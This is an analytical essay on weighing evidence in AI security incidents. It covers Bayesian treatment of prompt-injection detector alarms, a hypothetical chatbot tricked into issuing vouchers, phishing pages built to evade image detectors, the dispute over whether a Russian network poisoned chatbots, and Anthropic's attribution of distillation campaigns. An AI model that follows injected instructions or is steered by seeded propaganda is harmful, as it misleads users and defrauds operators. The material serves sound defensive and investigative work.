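All fifty vouchers were for the full £50. An attacker would ask for the maximum, but a chatbot that had lost its rules might also issue the maximum every time. If the amounts are equally probable under both explanations, they don't help the analyst choose between the two.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival is true. For the amounts, the ratio might be 90% divided by 90%, or 1. The analyst then finds that 45 of the 50 vouchers went to accounts less than a week old. The chance of that might be 80% if a fraudster was responsible but 2% if an update had gone wrong, since a bad update would affect old and new customers alike. That gives a ratio of 40.

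Bayes' rule shows how far the analyst should change their mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the analyst initially thought a faulty update was ten times as likely as an attack, the odds of an attack were 1 to 10. They are now 40 to 10, which would mean an 80% chance of an attack if these were the only two explanations, but the analyst has to make the same comparison with the others. A contractor running a test would also use new accounts, so the ratio between attack and test may be close to 1. A phone call to the security team would establish whether it was a test faster than another day with the account records.

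### Why most alarms are false

The odds before the evidence matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are injections. A detector catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In symbols, its alarms change the odds like this:

P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)]

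= (100 / 999,900) × (0.95 / 0.01) = 95 / 9,999

There are 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of alarms are real. The detector is still informative, because an alarm multiplies the odds of an injection by 95. But those odds started at about 1 to 10,000. If 10,000 of the prompts had been injections, about half of the alarms would have been real.

The company could look for a second signal, such as the chatbot calling its voucher tool straight after the suspicious prompt. Suppose the chatbot does this after half of all injections and 1% of other prompts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. If the two signals are independent, the odds of an injection become 4,750 to 9,999, a probability of about 32%.

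| | Injections | Other prompts | Share that are injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| The detector raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| The chatbot also calls the tool | 47.5 | 100 | 32% |

Even with two strong signals, an injection is therefore still less likely than not. A third independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability to about 96%.

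Independence here means that an ordinary prompt that sets off the detector is no more likely than other ordinary prompts to produce the second signal. That often isn't true. Suppose the second signal comes from another detector trained on the same examples. It also catches half of all injections and flags 1% of other prompts, so its ratio looks like 50. But a student who pastes in an article about prompt injection will set off both detectors, because both learned to look for the same phrases.

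If the second detector flags 40% of the first one's false alarms, then about 4,000 ordinary prompts set off both. Only 47.5 injections do, so about 1.2% of double alarms are real injections. Among prompts that have already set off the first detector, the second one's likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25. An analyst who used a ratio of 50 instead would put the chance of an injection at 32%. The company can measure this overlap by running the second detector on a few hundred of the first one's false alarms and counting how many it flags.

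### A phishing detector's uncertain pages

*Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar set of doubtful alarms at a security company in July 2022. The company sold a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real organisation's website to steal passwords. Several image-recognition models compared each page with genuine ones, including their logos and log-in forms. When the detector wasn't sure, it sent the page to a human analyst. The researchers wanted to know how many of these uncertain pages were adversarial examples.

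The researchers restricted their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, which left 9,174 uncertain pages out of hundreds of thousands that the detector had processed. Two of them went through screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. Only about 2% of the pages they looked at seemed even possibly adversarial. The other 98% were unlike the detector's training data. For example, one site had a new logo, and Netflix and others keep changing their backgrounds.

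The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used more than one. Twenty-five showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images, and 16 left out the company's name. One page asked visitors for their "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to confuse software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers do try to evade such detectors, with some success. That is probably right, but a blurred logo alone is weak evidence of intent, because a careless criminal might just have copied a small picture.

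The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) refers to gradient-based attacks, in which an attacker calculates which small changes to an image would most affect a model's score. None of the tricks on the 100 pages seems to have needed this. But the study can't show that such attacks never occur, mainly because a very effective adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and no analyst would see it. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and gradient-based changes can be too small to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page without asking the attacker. The study's website has screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can check the classification.

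These figures predate ChatGPT and describe only one image-based detector. Later evidence from real attacks is mostly consistent with them, with some exceptions. Ji, Lee and colleagues examined about 451,000 real phishing sites in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025). They found that phishers still used simple methods such as removing logos, but also attacked the detectors' processing steps directly. Attackers who target language models also seem to prefer simple methods, judging by the plain-language templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

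But like the phishing study, that scan would have missed calculated attacks, such as the random-looking strings researchers have used to get past models' restrictions. Simple attacks are clearly common, but nobody has a good estimate of how rare calculated ones are.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

An analyst with four explanations and a dozen pieces of evidence can easily lose track of what supports what. Many intelligence agencies teach a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for this. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to stop analysts from choosing a favourite explanation early and then collecting evidence for it. The method has eight steps:

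1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who disagree with each other.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include evidence that ought to exist but doesn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well that item fits each explanation.
4. Revise the explanations, and remove rows that fit all of them equally well.
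5. Try to disprove each explanation. The best one has the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask whether any of them could be wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones that lost.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

Removing rows in step 4 is like ignoring evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. But a matrix has no natural place for the base rate, so a team could fill one in correctly for a detector's alarm and forget that 99% of such alarms are false. A matrix also encourages people to count rows, and five news articles based on one press release can fill five rows although they are one piece of evidence.

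Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) are mostly discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that ACH reduced people's tendency to favour their first explanation, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty working analysts to use ACH or not in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). Those trained in ACH skipped some steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent.

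*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) also compared analysts who had just learned ACH with others from the same intake. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the group without it gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined the answers of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. In another experiment, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not significantly reduce bias.

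These were short exercises, and some used artificial problems, so ACH may work better in a long investigation. The matrix also lets readers see where they disagree with the analyst, a benefit the experiments didn't measure. A team could reasonably use ACH to show its reasoning, but it shouldn't tell readers that using ACH makes a conclusion more likely to be correct. The team would also do well to have several people fill in the matrix separately and average their probabilities.

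### Did the Pravda network seed chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, has traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network's real audience was machines. The project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* explains that its researchers found the websites so hard for people to use that automated distribution seemed to be the main purpose. They named the tactic "LLM grooming", though their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes only a "potential intent".

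Whether this was an attack on AI systems depends on the operators' intent. If they published articles to change chatbots' answers, they were attempting data poisoning. If they had other reasons and the articles reached chatbots only incidentally, it was propaganda that some AI systems handled badly.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, announced the following month that it had confirmed the theory. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), researchers in Manchester and Bern, then ran their own test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, they report false claims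 in only 5% of answers and say they think the main cause was data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

| | NewsGuard | Manchester and Bern |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
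| Linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The studies differ by a factor of nearly seven on how often chatbots repeated false claims, but much less on how often they linked to Pravda. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. According to the full text in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard asked about each claim once neutrally, once in a way that assumed it was true, and once as someone trying to produce misinformation. One prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. The Manchester and Bern team instead asked whether he had banned it. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) shows that none of the answers to that version linked to Pravda. In an informal retest by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claim.

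Both headline figures could be right. If neutral questions produced false claims 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other two question styles would need to average about 48% to give the overall figure. NewsGuard hasn't published the results by style or chatbot, so outsiders can't check this.

Different wording can't be the whole explanation, because both teams asked "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" and four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots answered yes. Timing may also have mattered, because by April a chatbot that searched the web for one of these claims could find NewsGuard's article debunking it.

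Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The first criticism is fair. On the second, NewsGuard's scoring rules are clearer than the criticism suggests, because it counted an answer that called the claim misinformation as a debunk. But it counted an answer that only urged caution as repeating the claim, so a stricter definition of repetition would have given a lower figure.

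The smaller figure has its own weaknesses. The 416 answers came from 13 questions, each asked 32 times, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time. The sample therefore contains much less information than 416 independent answers would. One important result, that broad questions never produced a link to Pravda, depends on just three questions.

Later studies show how strongly the choice of questions affects the rate. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that when the British think tank Demos tested chatbots with claims from a fake Russian human rights group, about 17% of the answers treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a rate of about 70% on questions limited to topics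 with little or no mainstream coverage. None of these rates measures the chance that an ordinary person will see propaganda.

### Evidence that only looks independent

The organisations that appear to have confirmed the seeding theory rely heavily on each other. Sadeghi and Blachez describe their audit as confirming the American Sunlight Project's report. That report had cited an earlier NewsGuard audit as evidence that Russian disinformation was already affecting chatbots. The American Sunlight Project now lists NewsGuard among the organisations that have documented LLM grooming. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, repeats the one-third figure without measuring it again. It uses the figure to justify filtering Russian propaganda out of the training data, which may be a sensible precaution.

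NewsGuard's figures also don't support its boldest statement, that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The audit found links to 92 articles.

The audit also does not show that the network's pages had got into the models' training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports how many pages from the network's main English-language site were in Common Crawl, which many developers use for training. The count rises from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Hardly any of these pages were in Common Crawl early enough to be used in training the models that NewsGuard tested, although some companies also collect web pages themselves. One of the chatbots quoted a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published. It must have found the article through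 a web search, which is where a data void would matter most.

### The evidence matrix

"Seeding" and "data void" aren't proper rivals as they stand, because somebody could seed a data void on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes LLM grooming as the targeting of such gaps, and Lawfare treats the two explanations as compatible. ACH works better with explanations that exclude each other, so the matrix uses these three:

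- **Seeding:** the operators publish for chatbots, and their articles change the answers.
- **Accidental void:** the operators publish for other reasons, but their articles change the answers where little else is available.
- **No effect:** whatever the operators want, the chatbots would have given much the same answers without them.

| Evidence | Seeding | Accidental void | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
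| Millions of articles a year, on sites with about 1,000 visitors a month | Fits | Fits less well | No bearing |
| The network started in April 2022, before ChatGPT | Fits less well | Fits | No bearing |
| A propagandist said in Moscow that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI" | Fits | Fits less well | No bearing |
| Site files that help automated crawlers find every page | Fits | Fits | No bearing |
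| Links to Pravda only after narrow questions | Fits if the operators target gaps | Fits | No bearing |
| Only four of the 21 false answers in the Manchester and Bern test used Pravda links as support | Fits less well | Fits less well | Fits |
| Blocking state-linked sites did not clearly reduce agreement with false claims | Fits less well | Fits less well | Fits |
| In a Latvian election study, Pravda made up 1% of citations to hostile sources | Fits less well | Fits less well | Fits |

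The row about crawlers can be dropped because it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. Most commercial websites publish similar files to appear in search results. The Czech news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* (Centrum.cz) says the network's founder began his career in web development and search optimisation, so he would probably have included such files anyway.

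The Moscow speech is weaker evidence than it looks. The speaker, John Mark Dougan, is an American who fled to Russia and makes propaganda there. NewsGuard's report doesn't show that he runs the network, though Centrum.cz cites a group of Russian exiles who think he has contributed to its influence on AI. The starting date isn't decisive either, since the operators could have found a new purpose for the network once chatbots became popular.

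The argument for accidental voids depends mainly on the row about narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues found no links to Pravda in 96 answers to broad questions and 34 in 320 answers to the rest. They argue that successful grooming would affect all kinds of question. But that is true only if the operator tries to flood every topic, and an operator who targets gaps would produce the same pattern as an accident. They reply that the network republishes almost anything pro-Kremlin, whereas an operator looking for gaps would concentrate on obscure stories. That is a better argument, but they didn't measure which stories the network chooses.

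The rows that favour "no effect" are the most interesting because neither side expected them. In the Manchester and Bern test, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. GDI blocked 191 sites that it associated with hostile states. Without the block, those sites turned up for 30 of 34 answers from Claude, and with the block they turned up for only one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. The claims may have reached the chatbot through other websites, since the Pravda network only copies what others have published.

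In *LLM grooming, measured*, written for a NATO research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. Most of these sources were openly official, such as state media. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, which fits poorly with both the data-void theory and seeding. Citations of these sources did not increase before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the citations mainly to how AI assistants choose sources.

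The evidence that the Pravda network greatly changed chatbots' answers is weak. The operators' intent is harder to judge. They clearly wanted machines to find their pages, but those machines could have been search engines, and a contractor might also publish huge numbers of articles to impress a client. DFRLab calls the network "almost certainly" an attempt to influence language models, which is more confidence than the matrix supports.

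### What would separate the accounts

Researchers could first measure how often chatbots accept false claims that nobody has published, for example by asking them why Zelensky banned an app that doesn't exist. If chatbots accept this premise as often as they accept that he banned Truth Social, the wording of the questions is causing the errors, and the Pravda network has little to do with them.

Researchers could test whether the network's articles affect chatbots' answers by repeating GDI's blocking test on the Pravda sites alone, with many more questions. If 35% of answers normally agree with the false claim, researchers would need about 330 answers with the block and 330 without it to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 25%. A chatbot company could do this more easily than outsiders because it has logs of the pages retrieved for each answer.

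Checking training data requires a different test. DFRLab gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model produced the rest almost word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published, so researchers will have to repeat the test on a newer model. Even a large number of archived pages may not be enough for a model to reproduce a site's text. Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian influence operation, but Llama couldn't reproduce any that DFRLab tried.

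None of these tests would show what the operators wanted. To investigate that, an analyst could compare the stories the network republishes with all the stories its sources publish. If the network makes extra copies of stories that Western media have ignored, the operators are probably looking for topics with little competing coverage, although they might be doing so to influence search engines. Site files that name AI companies' crawlers would be more specific evidence of an interest in AI. The best evidence would be a contract or internal message that sets a target for chatbot answers. It would be more convincing if it dated from before February 2025, when the theory became public and gave the operators a reason to boast about it.

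## Saying who was responsible

Once the retailer has confirmed that doctored receipts got vouchers out of its chatbot, it will want to know who sent them. The log shows which account was used. If thirty accounts share a payment card and a receipt template, the analyst can group them into a cluster, meaning activity that one person or team probably controls. The operator is whoever is at the keyboard. The sponsoring organisation is the gang, company or government that the operator works for, if there is one.

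A report can correctly identify the account used in an attack and still blame the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people who abused Claude, the company's family of models. In one case, criminals used an API key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. In another, an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who assumed the account had a single user would have attributed all those customers' activity to one person.

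The hardest step is often linking an operator to a sponsor. An employee who breaks another company's rules may be acting secretly or on a manager's orders. A government may have paid for an operation or only known about it. An analyst who traces traffic to a company's researcher has identified an operator, but still needs evidence that the company was behind the work, such as payments from the company, use of its servers, or use of the results in its products.

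### Evidence and false trails

| Evidence | What it can link or suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data | Accounts that use the same card | Criminals use stolen cards, and a reseller pays for many strangers |
| Network addresses | Accounts and servers that one team uses | Anyone can rent a proxy, which passes on traffic under its own address |
| Timing | Accounts that start and stop together, or an operator's working day | Scripts run at any hour, and many countries share a time zone |
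| Tools | Attacks that use the same rare program | Attackers sell, copy and steal tools |
| Language | Where an operator may come from | Many countries share a language, and AI models translate well |
| Targets | Who would want what the attacker took | Several organisations may want the same thing |
| Operators' mistakes | A real name, employer or address | An attacker can stage a mistake |

Mistakes are often the best evidence because the operator didn't mean to leave them. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal called frkoo who exposed the address of one of their servers and the access tokens for several Telegram bots. frkoo also registered a web domain that imitated the French national police, apparently as branding for a shop selling stolen card details. The server address is a useful lead, but an analyst can learn very little from the domain name about who owned it.

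Analysts therefore look for several kinds of evidence that agree. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) uses the SolarWinds break-in of 2020 as an example. Intruders hid malicious code in updates for Orion, a program that US government agencies and large companies used. Security experts attributed the operation to APT29, a hacking group backed by Russia. The code resembled the group's earlier malware, the intruders had stayed hidden for months by using legitimate log-ins, and they had chosen targets that would interest Russian intelligence.

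Rani and colleagues call this combination a robust foundation for attribution. That is true if the pieces of evidence are independent. Someone who wanted to implicate APT29 could read the published reports about it and copy several of its habits at once, so three matching habits may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Nobody knows how often attackers plant false trails like this, because investigators never discover the successful ones. A hacking contest shows how much confusion copying alone can cause. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2013 contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where twenty teams attacked each other's servers. The organisers' record of all the traffic was a great advantage to the researchers, who knew which team had sent each attack.

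Just under 35% of the unique attacks came from more than one team. Nunes and colleagues call these attacks "deceptive", although a team may have reused a rival's code simply because it worked. A program that tried to name the attacking team was right 37% of the time, or 62% after the researchers used logical rules to shorten the list of suspects, compared with 5% for random guesses. The program had the advantage of starting with a complete list of suspects, which real investigators rarely have.

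### Traces in adversarial examples

An attack on a machine learning model might contain traces of how it was made. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), from a team at MITRE, was an early attempt to find such traces in adversarial examples.

The researchers trained three image-recognition models on each of two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They attacked the models with three published methods. The fast gradient sign method changes the pixels in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The Carlini and Wagner method also searches for a small change, but uses more powerful optimisation. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and trained another model to identify where each altered image came from.

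| What the model had to identify | Random guessing | Photographs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack method | 33% | 50–78% | 66–100% |
| The image-recognition model that the attacker used | 33% | 50–83% | 84–100% |
| The settings of the attack | 33% | 28–70% | 32–100% |

The ranges cover different combinations of models and methods. Attack methods clearly leave traces, but the results are uneven. In one test with photographs, the model recognised only 10% of the DeepFool images and did no better than guessing at some of the settings.

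Dotter and colleagues couldn't rule out that their model had learned to recognise the size of the changes rather than anything more distinctive. They tried comparing images with changes of similar size, but the groups were too uneven to support a conclusion. The model also had no "unknown" category, so it would have classified an attack made by a fourth method as one of the three it was trained on.

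Even a perfect version of this technique would identify the method behind an attack, not the person. The team built its attacks with CleverHans, a software library that anyone can download. The technique could still help an analyst group attacks if several came from the same unusual method. It would not have helped with the phishing pages in the previous section, because those criminals blurred logos and misspelt "password".

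### Why skill is a weaker clue than before

Investigators have often treated skill as a sign of government involvement, because few other organisations could keep a team of specialists at work for months. Anthropic now writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI models provide the skilled labour. In the cases it describes, a politically motivated hacker with stolen API keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each kept up attacks on many victims. Anthropic thinks that a year earlier this would have taken many skilled people. Anyone can also download software such as PentAGI, which organises AI agents to carry out an attack.

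Skill is weaker evidence of a government's involvement if AI helps more criminals reach the same level. Suppose that 60% of government operations and 2% of criminal ones reach a certain level of skill, a likelihood ratio of 30. If criminal operations are ten times as common, an operation at that level has a 75% chance of being a government's. If AI then raises the criminal figure to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the chance to 13%.

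Before these models existed, Guitton and Korzak argued in a 2013 article, cited by Dotter and colleagues, that an attack's sophistication doesn't necessarily point to a particular attacker. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for the report, so those cases show that individuals can run such operations but not how many do.

Anthropic still names suspects on other grounds. It links an operation it calls GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage because one of the operators speaks Russian, the targets included Ukrainian and European governments, and the methods fit that kind of espionage. (The next section covers its attribution of an earlier campaign, GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.) The table above shows how each of these three clues can mislead. The targets are probably the hardest to fake in this case, since the operators would have had to spend months stealing documents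 they didn't want.

### The distillation disclosures

The largest public dispute about who attacked an AI system concerns distillation campaigns. Companies often distill their own models, using the outputs to train smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when other companies do this with Claude without permission. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want to use it have to go through resellers or accounts with false details.

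On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gave much larger figures.

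| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

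The daily averages, which assume that traffic covered the whole of each period, change the ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average over the period Anthropic counted is more than three times as high. Adding the June and September figures for Alibaba would count some traffic twice, because both include most or all of May.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company learned. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Others may have served only to answer a customer.

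Other companies had made similar complaints. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. Just Security, a website about national security law, adds that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. It also summarises a Google report describing attempts to copy Gemini and an increase in such attacks over the previous year. OpenAI sent a memo on the subject to a House of Representatives committee in February 2026, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee.

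That September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The US agencies add that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for it.

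### Three claims in each accusation

Each accusation combines three claims: that somebody coordinated the traffic, that the named company ran it, and that the company used the outputs to train a particular model. Anthropic has published different amounts of evidence for each claim.

| Company | Coordinated traffic | The company ran it | The outputs trained a named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing | Request metadata led to specific researchers | Anthropic names no model; the agencies name R1 and V3 |
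| Moonshot | Hundreds of accounts in February; a network of 5,380 in September | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff | Anthropic names no model; the agencies name Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched a public product plan | The traffic came before the release of a model that Anthropic doesn't name |
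| Alibaba | The same text in every request; traffic moved to other accounts after a ban | Anthropic blames "operators affiliated with Alibaba" without saying how it identified them | Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but gives no test results |
| Zhipu | 273 accounts used in rotation | Anthropic describes what employees did without saying how it identified them | Anthropic names the GLM family and says Zhipu "likely" used the outputs |
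| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 accounts, reached through proxies | The requests contained conversations between Xiaomi's models and their users | Anthropic refers only to future models |

The evidence for coordination is the strongest. Thousands of unrelated customers wouldn't send the same unusual text or change accounts on the same day. The main alternative explanation is a reseller, whose customers would share payment methods and addresses without sharing a purpose. Anthropic found a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, so investigators have to use the content of requests to tell which ones belong together.

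The agencies' warning signs have the same limitation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. These are good reasons to investigate an account, but a company that processes invoices overnight would show the same signs.

The shared proxies make it harder to show which company sent the traffic. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account pool alone therefore isn't enough to identify a company, and attributing traffic to the wrong company would make one company's total too high and another's too low.

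The most specific evidence is the metadata that led to researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. How much it proves depends on the kind of metadata, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Anyone could type a Moonshot executive's name into a sign-up form, but a private folder name from a company's computers, repeated in thousands of requests, would be much harder to fake.

The content of the requests can also point to a company. If someone sends Claude thousands of conversations from Xiaomi's own models, Xiaomi is an obvious suspect, but this doesn't quite prove that Xiaomi sent the requests, because people trade such records. Anthropic says many of these conversations had passed through independent routing services, which connect customers to several companies' models and could have kept copies. Anthropic also reports that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of Claude's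 exchanges from data vendors who had obtained them from such intermediaries.

SenseTime's case also shows that a company can train on Claude's outputs without running any of the accounts that collected them. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to monitor training. If so, Anthropic's logs, which it hasn't published, may record what went into the model. That would be better evidence than any comparison of finished models.

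The June letter about Alibaba said that the campaign began on 22 April. A version of Qwen that had finished training by then couldn't have learned from the campaign, although it might have learned from earlier traffic. Anthropic names three versions but doesn't match them to the periods when it saw the traffic.

The accounts of Moonshot's training data don't fully agree either. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the agencies' advisory links data from Fable to Kimi K3. The Moonshot section of Anthropic's September report mentions Opus, a different Claude model, but not Fable. The report therefore doesn't confirm this part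 of the accusation, though the government may have evidence that Anthropic left out.

### "High confidence" and the case of MiniMax

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence". In September it used the same phrase for campaigns by "specific PRC-based labs". In both cases the phrase applies to the judgement about which company was responsible, not to the claim that the outputs were used to train a particular model.

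The September report makes a weaker argument about MiniMax. It says MiniMax used a shell company to build a proxy service that offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic writes that this "suggests" MiniMax set up the service to collect exchanges for training.

A simpler explanation for that list of models is that people in China can buy access to Chinese models directly, so they have little reason to pay a proxy for it. A reseller that wanted only to make money might therefore offer the same selection. If 90% of services built to collect data and 80% of ordinary resellers would leave out Chinese models, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

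Anthropic also doesn't explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax, though it says the two have no obvious links. Company records or shared staff would support that connection. Saved conversations on the proxy's servers and a record of their transfer to MiniMax would support the claim about purpose. The February accusation rests on other evidence.

### Replies and interests

The accused companies have said little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise innocent companies not to comment.

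Alibaba hadn't replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it reported on the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address whether Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, in its September report.

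There is little independent assessment. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same people and behaviour on their own systems in some of the February cases. This is useful, but Anthropic doesn't name the partners or say which cases they confirmed. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on distillation, but testimony like this spreads the companies' findings and isn't a check on them.

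The agencies' advisory is the best candidate for independent confirmation, since intelligence services can collect evidence inside China that Anthropic can't. But the traffic passed through the companies' systems, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, so the advisory and Anthropic's reports may rely partly on the same logs. The US government is also competing with China over AI, so it isn't neutral.

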